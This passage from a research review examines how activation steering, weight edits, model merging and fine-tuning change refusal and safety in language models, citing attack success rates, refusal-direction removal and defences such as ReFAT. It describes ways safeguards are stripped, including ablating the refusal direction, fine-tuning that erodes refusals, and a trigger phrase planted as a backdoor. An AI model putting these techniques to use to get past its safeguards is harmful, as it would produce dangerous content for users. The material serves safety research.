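The meaning of a trait poorly predicted its effect on attacks. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful. Li and colleagues therefore compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. They defined a vector's effect as the change in attack success rate per unit of steering strength. For example, if the rate is 10% at a strength of −1.5 and 40% at 1.5, the effect is 10 percentage points per unit. For the jailbreak with the clearest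 pattern, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85–91% of the variation in this effect in five of the six models, and almost none in Qwen 3B. In Qwen 7B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise the success rate by about 12.5 percentage points per unit more than a vector with a similarity of 0.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the damage, but removing the overlap didn't prevent most of it. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal has more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the component they removed.

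### Correcting a steering vector

Li and Kasneci replied that the loss of safety can be separated from the vector's intended effect if training finds the direction to remove. As described earlier, their corrected vectors brought the average attack success rate close to or below the unsteered model's. The table shows that the highest success rate for any combination of trait and attack also fell.

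| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

The correction also worked against three adaptive attacks that Li and Kasneci left out of training. Across all the strengths and attacks they tried, no corrected vector raised average attack success by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered model. On average, the corrected vectors kept 105% of their intended effect in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. They raised the false refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

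The training procedure limits how much of its intended effect a candidate vector can lose and how many false refusals it can cause. Whenever a vector exceeds one of these limits, the procedure puts more weight on that limit. Without the limit on false refusals, steering Llama towards corrigibility raised false refusals by 13.2 points. With neither limit, false refusals rose by 50.4 points, and the corrigibility score fell below the unsteered model's. The direction that most improves safety therefore also affects other behaviour, and separating these effects depends on finding a suitable compromise.

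Li and Kasneci chose their three main traits because models respond to them reliably, and none of the three is about refusal. Their method may work less well for the problem Goyal and Daumé III found, where both the intended effect and the side effect are changes in refusal.

### Forecasting side effects

Developers could avoid a lot of testing if they could predict a steering vector's side effects from the vector itself. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, ranging from brevity and empathy to the detection of harmful intent. Between 47 and 52 of these could be steered reliably, depending on the model. For each steerable behaviour, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored the answers on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale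 from 1 to 4. They measured the side effect on a behaviour as the slope of its score against steering strength.

Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, and the largest changed it by more than one point. Many of the side effects came from a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation.

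The size of a side effect depended more on the behaviour affected, which alone explained 34–49% of the variation, than on the behaviour steered, which explained 5–15%. Some behaviours seem easily disturbed by many different vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, effects on initiative and the use of examples are repeatedly among the largest.

The sign of a side effect is harder to predict. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is symmetric, but their side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several variants.

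Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They train a linear map $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, and a probe $r_j$ that recognises behaviour $j$ at the later layer. For a steering vector $v_i$, the predicted side effect is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe is (0.6, −0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, which suggests that steering will strengthen the behaviour. But if the map turns the steering vector into (0.5, 1) by the later layer, the dot product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.5, so the forecast is that steering will weaken the behaviour.

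For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, whereas repeated measurements would correlate with each other at about 0.8 to 0.9. These forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests. The forecasts also depend on an automated judge, which met the researchers' standard for agreement with a human rater on only four of 15 behaviours.

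Ong and colleagues also found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict a vector's effect on refusal, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.24 in checks on Gemma-3-4B. Li and colleagues found a strong relationship, but theirs was for a jailbreak, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts. The relationship was also absent in Li and colleagues' smallest model, which is close in size to Gemma-3-4B. Low similarity to the refusal direction is therefore not good evidence that a vector is safe to use.

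### Effects across seven areas of safety

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five steering methods on three models to increase harmful compliance, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They measured the effects on 17 datasets in seven areas, covering those three behaviours as well as reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

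They measure side effects with entanglement, the root mean square of the changes in all the areas they weren't trying to steer. If three scores change by 3, −4 and 0 points, the plain average is −0.3, which makes the changes look negligible. The entanglement is $\sqrt{(9 + 16 + 0)/3}$, or about 2.9.

Siu and colleagues found the largest changes in social behaviours and in moral and political judgment, where average entanglement was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case. Papers on steering often report results only for mathematics and general knowledge, which resemble reasoning, the area that changed least.

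The direction of a side effect could differ between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Some side effects were improvements. Removing refusals with a difference in means made two models less likely to distort a user's opinion when rephrasing it. Entanglement counts such improvements in the same way as damage. The experiments on harmfulness removed refusals rather than adding them, so they provide weaker evidence about the side effects of steering a model to be safer.

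Conditional steering, based on CAST, reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. For harmfulness, it caused less entanglement than steering every prompt with no limit on side effects, and was just as effective. It did poorly for bias, probably because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the system steered too often. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama from contradicting a supplied text, the model became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

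### Whether finer features are cleaner

If a steering vector mixes several concepts, smaller units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, might give more precise control. This type of network rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, removed the features most closely aligned with refusal and compared this with ordinary steering against refusal. They counted an output as harmful compliance only if it was unsafe and coherent.

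Removing features and steering had similar side effects in Gemma-2-9B at moderate strength. When each method produced about 15% harmful compliance, removing features left MMLU 0.6 points higher and GSM8K 2 points higher than steering did. At about 20% compliance, removing features left MMLU 2.2 points lower and GSM8K 4.7 points lower than steering did.

Luo and colleagues also compared the methods at equal total changes to the activations. Removing features at one layer produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful compliance than steering across all layers, but most of this difference came from concentrating the change in one layer rather than from using features. Steering at that same layer produced even more harmful compliance. With the largest change, it produced 49.6%, against 20.9% for removing features, and reduced mathematical performance less.

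Model size also mattered. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features lowered GSM8K by 44 to 50 points more than steering did. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, removing features kept a large advantage over steering at all layers, but Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the single-layer comparison in those models. They found that ordinary steering preserved ability better when the goal was to add refusals.

Testing on a single benchmark can miss damage to other abilities. In one control experiment, removing 1,600 random features from Gemma-2-9B lowered its MMLU score only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but cut its GSM8K score from 70.0% to 38.3%.

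### Side effects of weight edits

Researchers have documented more harm from steering than from weight edits, partly because they have tested weight edits on fewer kinds of behaviour. Weight edits can also cause harm. In experiments by Kasliwal and colleagues, a weight edit meant to make Llama refuse crime requests also made it refuse far more requests for sexual content.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) directly compare general ability in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. Their method turns a steering vector into a rank-one weight edit. The edit's output points along the steering vector. Its input direction combines the main input directions of the weight matrix, with signs chosen so that adding the edit pushes the model towards the trait on an average input. Subtracting the edit suppresses the trait. The table averages their results for suppressing evil, hallucination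 and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Trait score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.0 | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Steering | 63.8 | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Steer2Edit | 3.6 | 63.4% | 75.1% |
| Training-free task vector | 5.7 | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuned task vector | 22.3 | 67.3% | 76.1% |

The training-free edit suppressed the traits far better than steering and did not measurably reduce general ability. Steer2Edit suppressed them slightly more but lost about five points on MMLU, so the choice of weight edit mattered more here than the choice between weights and activations. Some edits did much more damage when used to strengthen a trait. Adding a fine-tuned task vector for evil lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 77.1% to 60.0%. Steering lowered it only to 75.8% but strengthened the trait much less. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026),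 a weight edit lowered the same model's MMLU accuracy by 8.4 points and steering lowered it by 8.3.

The broadest evidence on resistance to attack comes from studying merging, in which a developer adds task vectors from specialist models to a safe one. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three safe models, using two kinds of task vector, four merging methods and five strengths. One kind of vector came from training on mathematics, and the other from a public model whose developers had removed its refusals. The table shows attack success rates on 50 harmful requests before and after adding the mathematics vector at a strength of 0.6.

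| Model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Optimised attack, before | Optimised attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 10% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 64% | 50% | 54% |

Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement on plain requests to the way their judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Even so, the mathematics vector didn't make Qwen or Llama easier to attack, an effect that many steering vectors for unrelated traits had on models. Mistral, which had weaker safety training, became less safe on plain requests.

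The merged Qwen and Llama models looked about equally safe on plain requests, but a set of public jailbreaks succeeded 66–76% of the time against Qwen and 22–24% against Llama. Gemma-2-9B with the mathematics vector answered 2% of plain harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones. The original Gemma already answered 64% of the disguised requests, so the merge didn't cause this weakness. A test of robust specificity therefore needs the unedited model's results under the same attack.

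Ma and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful part of a task vector before merging, much as Li and Kasneci did for steering vectors. They found the main directions of the weight difference between a safe model and a version whose refusal direction had been removed, then deleted those directions from the task vector. In Qwen, this cut the attack success rate on plain requests from 46% to 18% after a merge with the model whose refusal direction had been removed, and the GSM8K score stayed at 80%. The success rate barely changed, from 47% to 45%, when the other model had lost its refusals through fine-tuning.

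Safety edits can also damage each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful medical prompts are and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four different methods. The merged models still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks, compared with 88% for the refusal specialist. But they graded harm with at most 12.9% accuracy, down from the other specialist's 77%. They also complied with only 73–81% of harmless prompts, compared with 93% for the original Gemma.

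The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't change the weights in opposite directions. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, which Choudhary and colleagues consider the main cause. Its training set was also about 29 times as large. When they retrained the refusal model on the same number of examples as the grader, the merged models from three of the four methods still graded at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. The model from the fourth graded 20.0% correctly, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Scaling the two original vectors to equal length before merging would test their explanation better, but they haven't yet tried it.

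## Whether the effects survive further training

The tests so far measured models straight after an intervention, but many models are trained further before use. A hospital might download a repaired model and fine-tune it on its own notes. This fine-tuning can change the edited weights along with the rest. It doesn't change a steering vector, which is separate from the model's weights, but the vector may work less well on the fine-tuned model.

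### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

By 2023, developers could pay to fine-tune commercial models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then gave it 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 gave its highest harm rating.

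| Model | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after | Dolly, before | Dolly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberately harmful training data did much more damage. Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5's rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original rate.

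Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for signs of forgetting in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this both at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer.

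In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. At the end of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones, so the models hadn't lost the distinction. Just before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether this shrinkage causes the weaker refusals.

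The effect of further training depended on the data. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly left them unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics training raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of the process. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each target token and lowers the scores of other tokens, with the likeliest ones losing most. If a model currently tends to refuse, the usual openings of a refusal are among those likely tokens. In a simplified version with one token per answer, where safe and unsafe answers use different tokens, the change in the probability of a safe answer, $s$, is

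$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2 + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of safe and unsafe answers that use token $i$, and $p_i$ is that token's share of the training data. Huang and colleagues call the first two terms the rebound force and the last one the driving force.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, always with the same token, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over four tokens. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875. If the safe answers were also spread evenly over four tokens, it would be −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2. Training data that contains none of these tokens has a driving force of zero, so safety declines in both cases, but more than four times as fast when the safe answers all use the same token. The full formula also includes how much training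 on one prompt affects the response to another.

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B safety training on four datasets of increasing variety. Models trained on the less varied datasets lost their safety faster, even when the later training data was Alpaca. The forces are too complex to measure in models of this size, so the experiments are consistent with the theory but don't confirm the formula. The results still give developers a reason to vary the wording of refusals in training data.

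### An edit that stays while its effect fades

Later training can weaken embedded edits, just as it can weaken safety training. Glass and colleagues tested whether their two edits, one suppressing refusal and the other shortening answers, would survive it. They further trained each edited version of their five models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, with either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, updating all the weights. The supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. The RLHF used prompts from an Anthropic dataset and a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

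The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused and the average length, in tokens, of its answers to requests for a brief summary.

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, edited | Refusal, supervised | Refusal, RLHF | Length, original | Length, edited | Length, supervised | Length, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
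| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Glass and colleagues measure how much of an edit's effect remains with a preservation score:

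$$P = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate, or the answer length for the other edit. A score of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model behaves as it did before the edit. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the score is (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so a little over half the effect had gone. For answer length it is (169.8 − 70.2) / (169.8 − 85.1) = 1.18, because the answers had become even shorter.

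On average, the refusal edit kept 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after RLHF. The brevity edit kept 73% after supervised fine-tuning and 103% after RLHF. The 73% average is lower because of Qwen3-14B, whose answers were short to begin with, and SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers returned to their original length.

The obvious explanation would be that training had undone the edit, so the researchers checked the weights. Their recovery ratio measures how far the edited matrices have returned to their original strength along the steering direction $d$:

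$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{fine-tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}$$

A ratio of 0 means no return and 1 means a full return. The ratio averaged 0.004 over the 20 training runs and never exceeded 0.019.

Even when the ratio is low, later training could have restored part of the original pattern, so they also calculated what fraction of the edit it had cancelled. Suppose an edit changes two weights by (−2, 0) and later training changes them by (0.01, 1). The second change is about half as large as the edit, but it cancels only 0.01 of the edit's 2 units, or 0.5%. In the experiments this fraction averaged 0.09% and was at most 0.79%. Training changed the weights about three times as much along the steering direction as along a random direction, but almost none of that change moved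 them back towards their original values.

An edit can therefore remain in the weights after most of its effect is gone. After supervised fine-tuning, SOLAR-10.7B refused 62% of the harmful requests, slightly more than before the edit, even though over 99% of the edit remained in the weights. A developer who checked only the weights would have wrongly concluded that the edit still worked.

Even if a corrected model passes a behavioural test, the unwanted behaviour can still return quickly when the model is trained on similar data again. In experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour into a model, trained it out, and then reintroduced the original data. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned, even from the same starting level. They found the same pattern with misaligned behaviour.

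The preservation score may overstate how much of the refusal edit's effect disappeared. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning, the models' average refusal rate rose from 90% to 94%. The edited models reached only 61%, so the edit still made a large difference. Even in SOLAR, where the edit appears from the score to have been completely reversed, the edited model refused 62% of requests after training, compared with 79% for the unedited model.

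### What the experiment leaves open

These results don't establish that RLHF preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning, because the two runs used different datasets and the supervised run had a learning rate ten times as high. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers were refusals, or roughly 260 examples that directly opposed the refusal edit. RLHF used only the prompts from its dataset, so the pressure towards refusal came indirectly, through the reward model. Varying the number of refusals in one dataset would show how much these examples matter, but the researchers haven't done that.

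A bigger gap for safety is that neither edit made a model refuse more. Refusal may have returned easily because the models could already refuse and the new data reinforced it. Further training could instead weaken an edit that adds refusal, such as ROSI, because ordinary fine-tuning data consists mostly of helpful answers and can weaken the refusals that a developer trained in. Such an edit might last as well as the brevity edit did, or it might fade quickly.

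The experiment also didn't compare these models with ones that learned the same behaviour through training, so it can't show whether embedded steering lasts longer than ordinary safety training. How refusal came back is also unknown. Glass and colleagues examined only the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices. They suspect that the recovered refusals no longer depend on the original steering direction, which they could have tested by steering the fine-tuned models again.

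### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

The simplest way to repair an open model is to add a safety vector, as RESTA does. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one round of fine-tuning followed by one repair. If the model's owner fine-tunes it again, someone has to repeat the repair, choose its strength and retest the result. The old vector may also work less well as further training makes the model less like the one it was derived from.

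Steering has an advantage here, because a developer can compute a new vector from the fine-tuned model in minutes. Glass and colleagues recommend this over embedding wherever the developer can run extra code. The old vector may no longer match the fine-tuned model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models through instruction tuning and found that it drifted steadily, with the largest shift early in training.

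Recomputing may not recover the whole signal, though. When Cao and colleagues trained new classifiers on the models with weaker refusals, the separation just before the answer was 67% of its original size, compared with 38% for the old classifiers. Results after harmful training are less encouraging. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the best steering run on a Llama model brought its refusal rate back to only 0.37, compared with 0.92 before the training.

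It might be better to intervene at the end of the request, where the signal for harm survives. A system could check for harm there and steer towards refusal only when it finds it, much as CAST does. Cao and colleagues leave this for future work. Such a system could miss many harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, since their classifiers flagged only 27–51% of them at that position, even in the original models. False alarms would be a smaller problem, because the classifiers flagged just 1–6% of harmless requests written to sound dangerous.

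In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) corrected a drifted model while it was running, although their target was honesty. They computed an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B and set a threshold between honest and dishonest activations. Both of their methods leave a token's activation unchanged if its projection onto this direction is above the threshold. If the projection is below the threshold, one method moves it to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 4 and a target of 7, both methods leave a projection of 5 unchanged, but the first moves a projection of 3 to 7 and the second moves it to 5.

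After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model became broadly misaligned, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering to a fixed target raised the score to 79.4%, and reflection raised it to 74.6%. The steering vector came from the model before fine-tuning and, in this case, still worked afterwards.

Both scores are well above the original model's, so steering did more than reverse the damage. It raised the undamaged model's honesty by a similar amount. Moving activations to a fixed target also lowered this model's scores on general benchmarks, because many ordinary tokens fell below the threshold. Refusal is among the behaviours Herbster and colleagues still want to test, and the results for the drifting refusal direction suggest refusal could be harder to correct this way.

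### Steering during training

A developer can steer a model during fine-tuning instead of repairing it afterwards. Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 using persona vectors, difference-in-means vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or malice. The developer adds the vector while the model trains on questionable data and removes it when training ends. Lambert explains that the model then doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

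A developer can try to prevent a trait by steering the model towards it during training, then removing the steering vector. Suppose the training data fits best when activations have a projection of 5 onto the "evil" direction, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training pushes the projection up. If the developer adds a vector that contributes 4, the total is 6, and training pushes it down to 5. Removing the vector then leaves the model at 1, lower than where it started.

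In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in real training runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and had another model rate its malice from 0 to 100. After training on moderately malicious answers, it scored 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it. For the most malicious answers, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. Steering also reduced the trait in models that already had it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. The reversal only partly explains the defence, which still partly worked when the researchers removed the reversed part of the training signal.

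The protection also blocks some useful learning. When the malicious answers were written in capital letters, ordinary training taught the model to write 99.4% in capitals, and steering cut this to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. A model fine-tuned with this protection to adopt a company's house style could therefore fail to learn part of that style.

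Steering against one trait during training can also change refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering at several strengths. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, without steering and at the highest strength.

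| Model | Hallucination data, unsteered | Hallucination data, steered | Sycophancy data, unsteered | Sycophancy data, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector preserved refusals much better than it prevented hallucination, which remained at 70% or higher in all three models. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted this. The sycophancy results were mixed. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate didn't change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so a check of general ability would not have revealed these changes. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

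### Making refusal less dependent on one signal

Another approach is to prepare the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, taught models to refuse even when the usual refusal signal is missing. During training, their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and still trains the model to refuse. It recomputes the direction every four steps because the activations keep changing. The main training data is half harmful requests and half harmless requests with helpful answers.

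The table shows how often two attacks succeeded. One removes the refusal direction, and the other, PAIR, uses a second language model to reword harmful requests.

| Model | Direction removed, original | Direction removed, refusal training | Direction removed, ReFAT | PAIR, original | PAIR, refusal training | PAIR, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
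| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data but didn't remove the direction, so the extra robustness must come from removing it. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates changed by less than a point. Some attacks still worked, especially those that led the model to answer in another language or in heavy slang.

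This could also help refusals survive later training. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals shrinks the separation along the refusal direction, so it may do less damage to refusals in a model that relies less on that direction. But Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune the protected models afterwards in their main experiments, so this is still a hypothesis.

Later papers differ on how to handle the refusal direction as it moves during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried updating it during training, as ReFAT does, but found this too unstable and used a direction computed beforehand. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* deals with later training more directly, by limiting how far fine-tuning can change the model's projections onto the refusal direction. Whoever does the fine-tuning has to apply this limit, so a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose it on its customers, but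 nobody can impose it on people who download the weights.

### Deliberate removal

All these remedies rely on the person training the model wanting it to stay safe. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect safeguards from someone who doesn't. In 2023, Qi and colleagues pointed to early work that made harmful tasks harder for small models to learn, and Cao and colleagues cite several later methods that harden a model before release. Despite this work, anyone with unrestricted access to an open model can still remove its safeguards by further training, which Glass and colleagues treat as a known property of such models. Huang and colleagues suspect that lasting protection would require much deeper changes to a model than current fine-tuning makes.

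A company that keeps its weights private can screen customers' training data, mix in safety examples and test each fine-tuned model before release. Screening can't catch everything, since even harmless data can weaken refusals. Tests can miss problems too. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of prohibited requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the same requests included a secret phrase, the rate was 63.3%.

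## What each approach shows about how refusal is encoded

When an intervention changes how often a model refuses, it is tempting to conclude that researchers have found where the model encodes refusal. That conclusion combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- A direction can control refusal. Researchers test this by adding the direction to a model's activations. If the model then declines harmless requests, the direction can cause refusal.
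- The model normally uses that direction. Here the test is to remove the direction while the model processes harmful requests. If the model stops refusing but still writes sensible text, its ordinary refusals probably depended on the direction.
- Particular weights store refusal. This requires changing those weights alone and showing that a similar change to other weights has much less effect.

Steering provides good evidence for the claims about directions, because Arditi and colleagues ran both of those tests in 13 models. Many weight edits add refusals, which shows only that the edited weights can produce refusals, not where the model stored refusal before the edit. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained only the MLP channels that had scored lowest for importance, Gemma-3-4B still refused far more crime requests than before. A model can evidently learn to refuse using weights that played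 little part in its earlier refusals. Edits that remove refusals are also hard to interpret, because refusals can return after fine-tuning while the edit stays in the weights.

Removing a direction can push activations to values that the model never produces on its own. Activation patching is less disruptive because it uses activations from real requests. Researchers run the model on a harmful and a harmless request, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and check whether the model's tendency to refuse changes. The copied activation may still form an unusual combination with the others.

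### How many directions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions researchers need to control refusal. They call this number the steering dimensionality. Up to that number, extra directions should make control stronger, or at least no weaker. Beyond it, they should add almost nothing. Both conditions have to hold for adding directions and for removing them:

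$$h' = h + V^\top\alpha, \qquad h' = (I - P)\,h$$

The rows of $V$ are the directions, $\alpha$ contains their strengths, and $P$ projects an activation onto the subspace those directions span. A response counts as a success only if it changes in the intended way and is coherent. If removing a subspace makes a model comply with 40 of 50 requests but 10 of those answers are incoherent, the score is 60%.

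One study examined two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety refusals, it compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. For refusals in general contexts, it attached either a refusing or a helpful answer to each harmless question and compared the activations at the last token. It then extracted one, two, three or five directions using three methods: clustering the differences, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition.

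A single direction was enough to control safety refusals in both Qwen and Llama. Adding more directions barely increased refusals of harmless requests, and removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests even when the prompt told the model to decline them. Several different directions worked about equally well. All three extraction methods produced effective directions in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama.

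Removing five directions wasn't enough to control general refusals. In Llama, it had little effect in any of four test settings. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but made much of the text incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusals also did little to stop the models from refusing harmless questions when instructed to refuse everything.

The safety result agrees with that of Arditi and colleagues. The general result is harder to interpret because the directions came from completed answers. At the end of a refusal, the activations may represent the text just written more than the decision to write it. The instruction to refuse also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still attend to it. Five directions failed, but a better-chosen single direction might succeed. A fairer test would compare activations just before the answer begins, using the same harmless questions with and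 without the instruction.

Several directions can work even if the model has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose the toy model refuses exactly when an activation's projection onto (0.8, 0.6) exceeds 4. Adding 5 × (1, 0) to the harmless average (1, 2) gives (6, 2), with a projection of 6, so the model refuses. Removing (1, 0) from the harmful average (5, 5) leaves (0, 5), with a projection of 3, so it complies. The direction (1, 0) passes both tests because it overlaps with the one the model uses.

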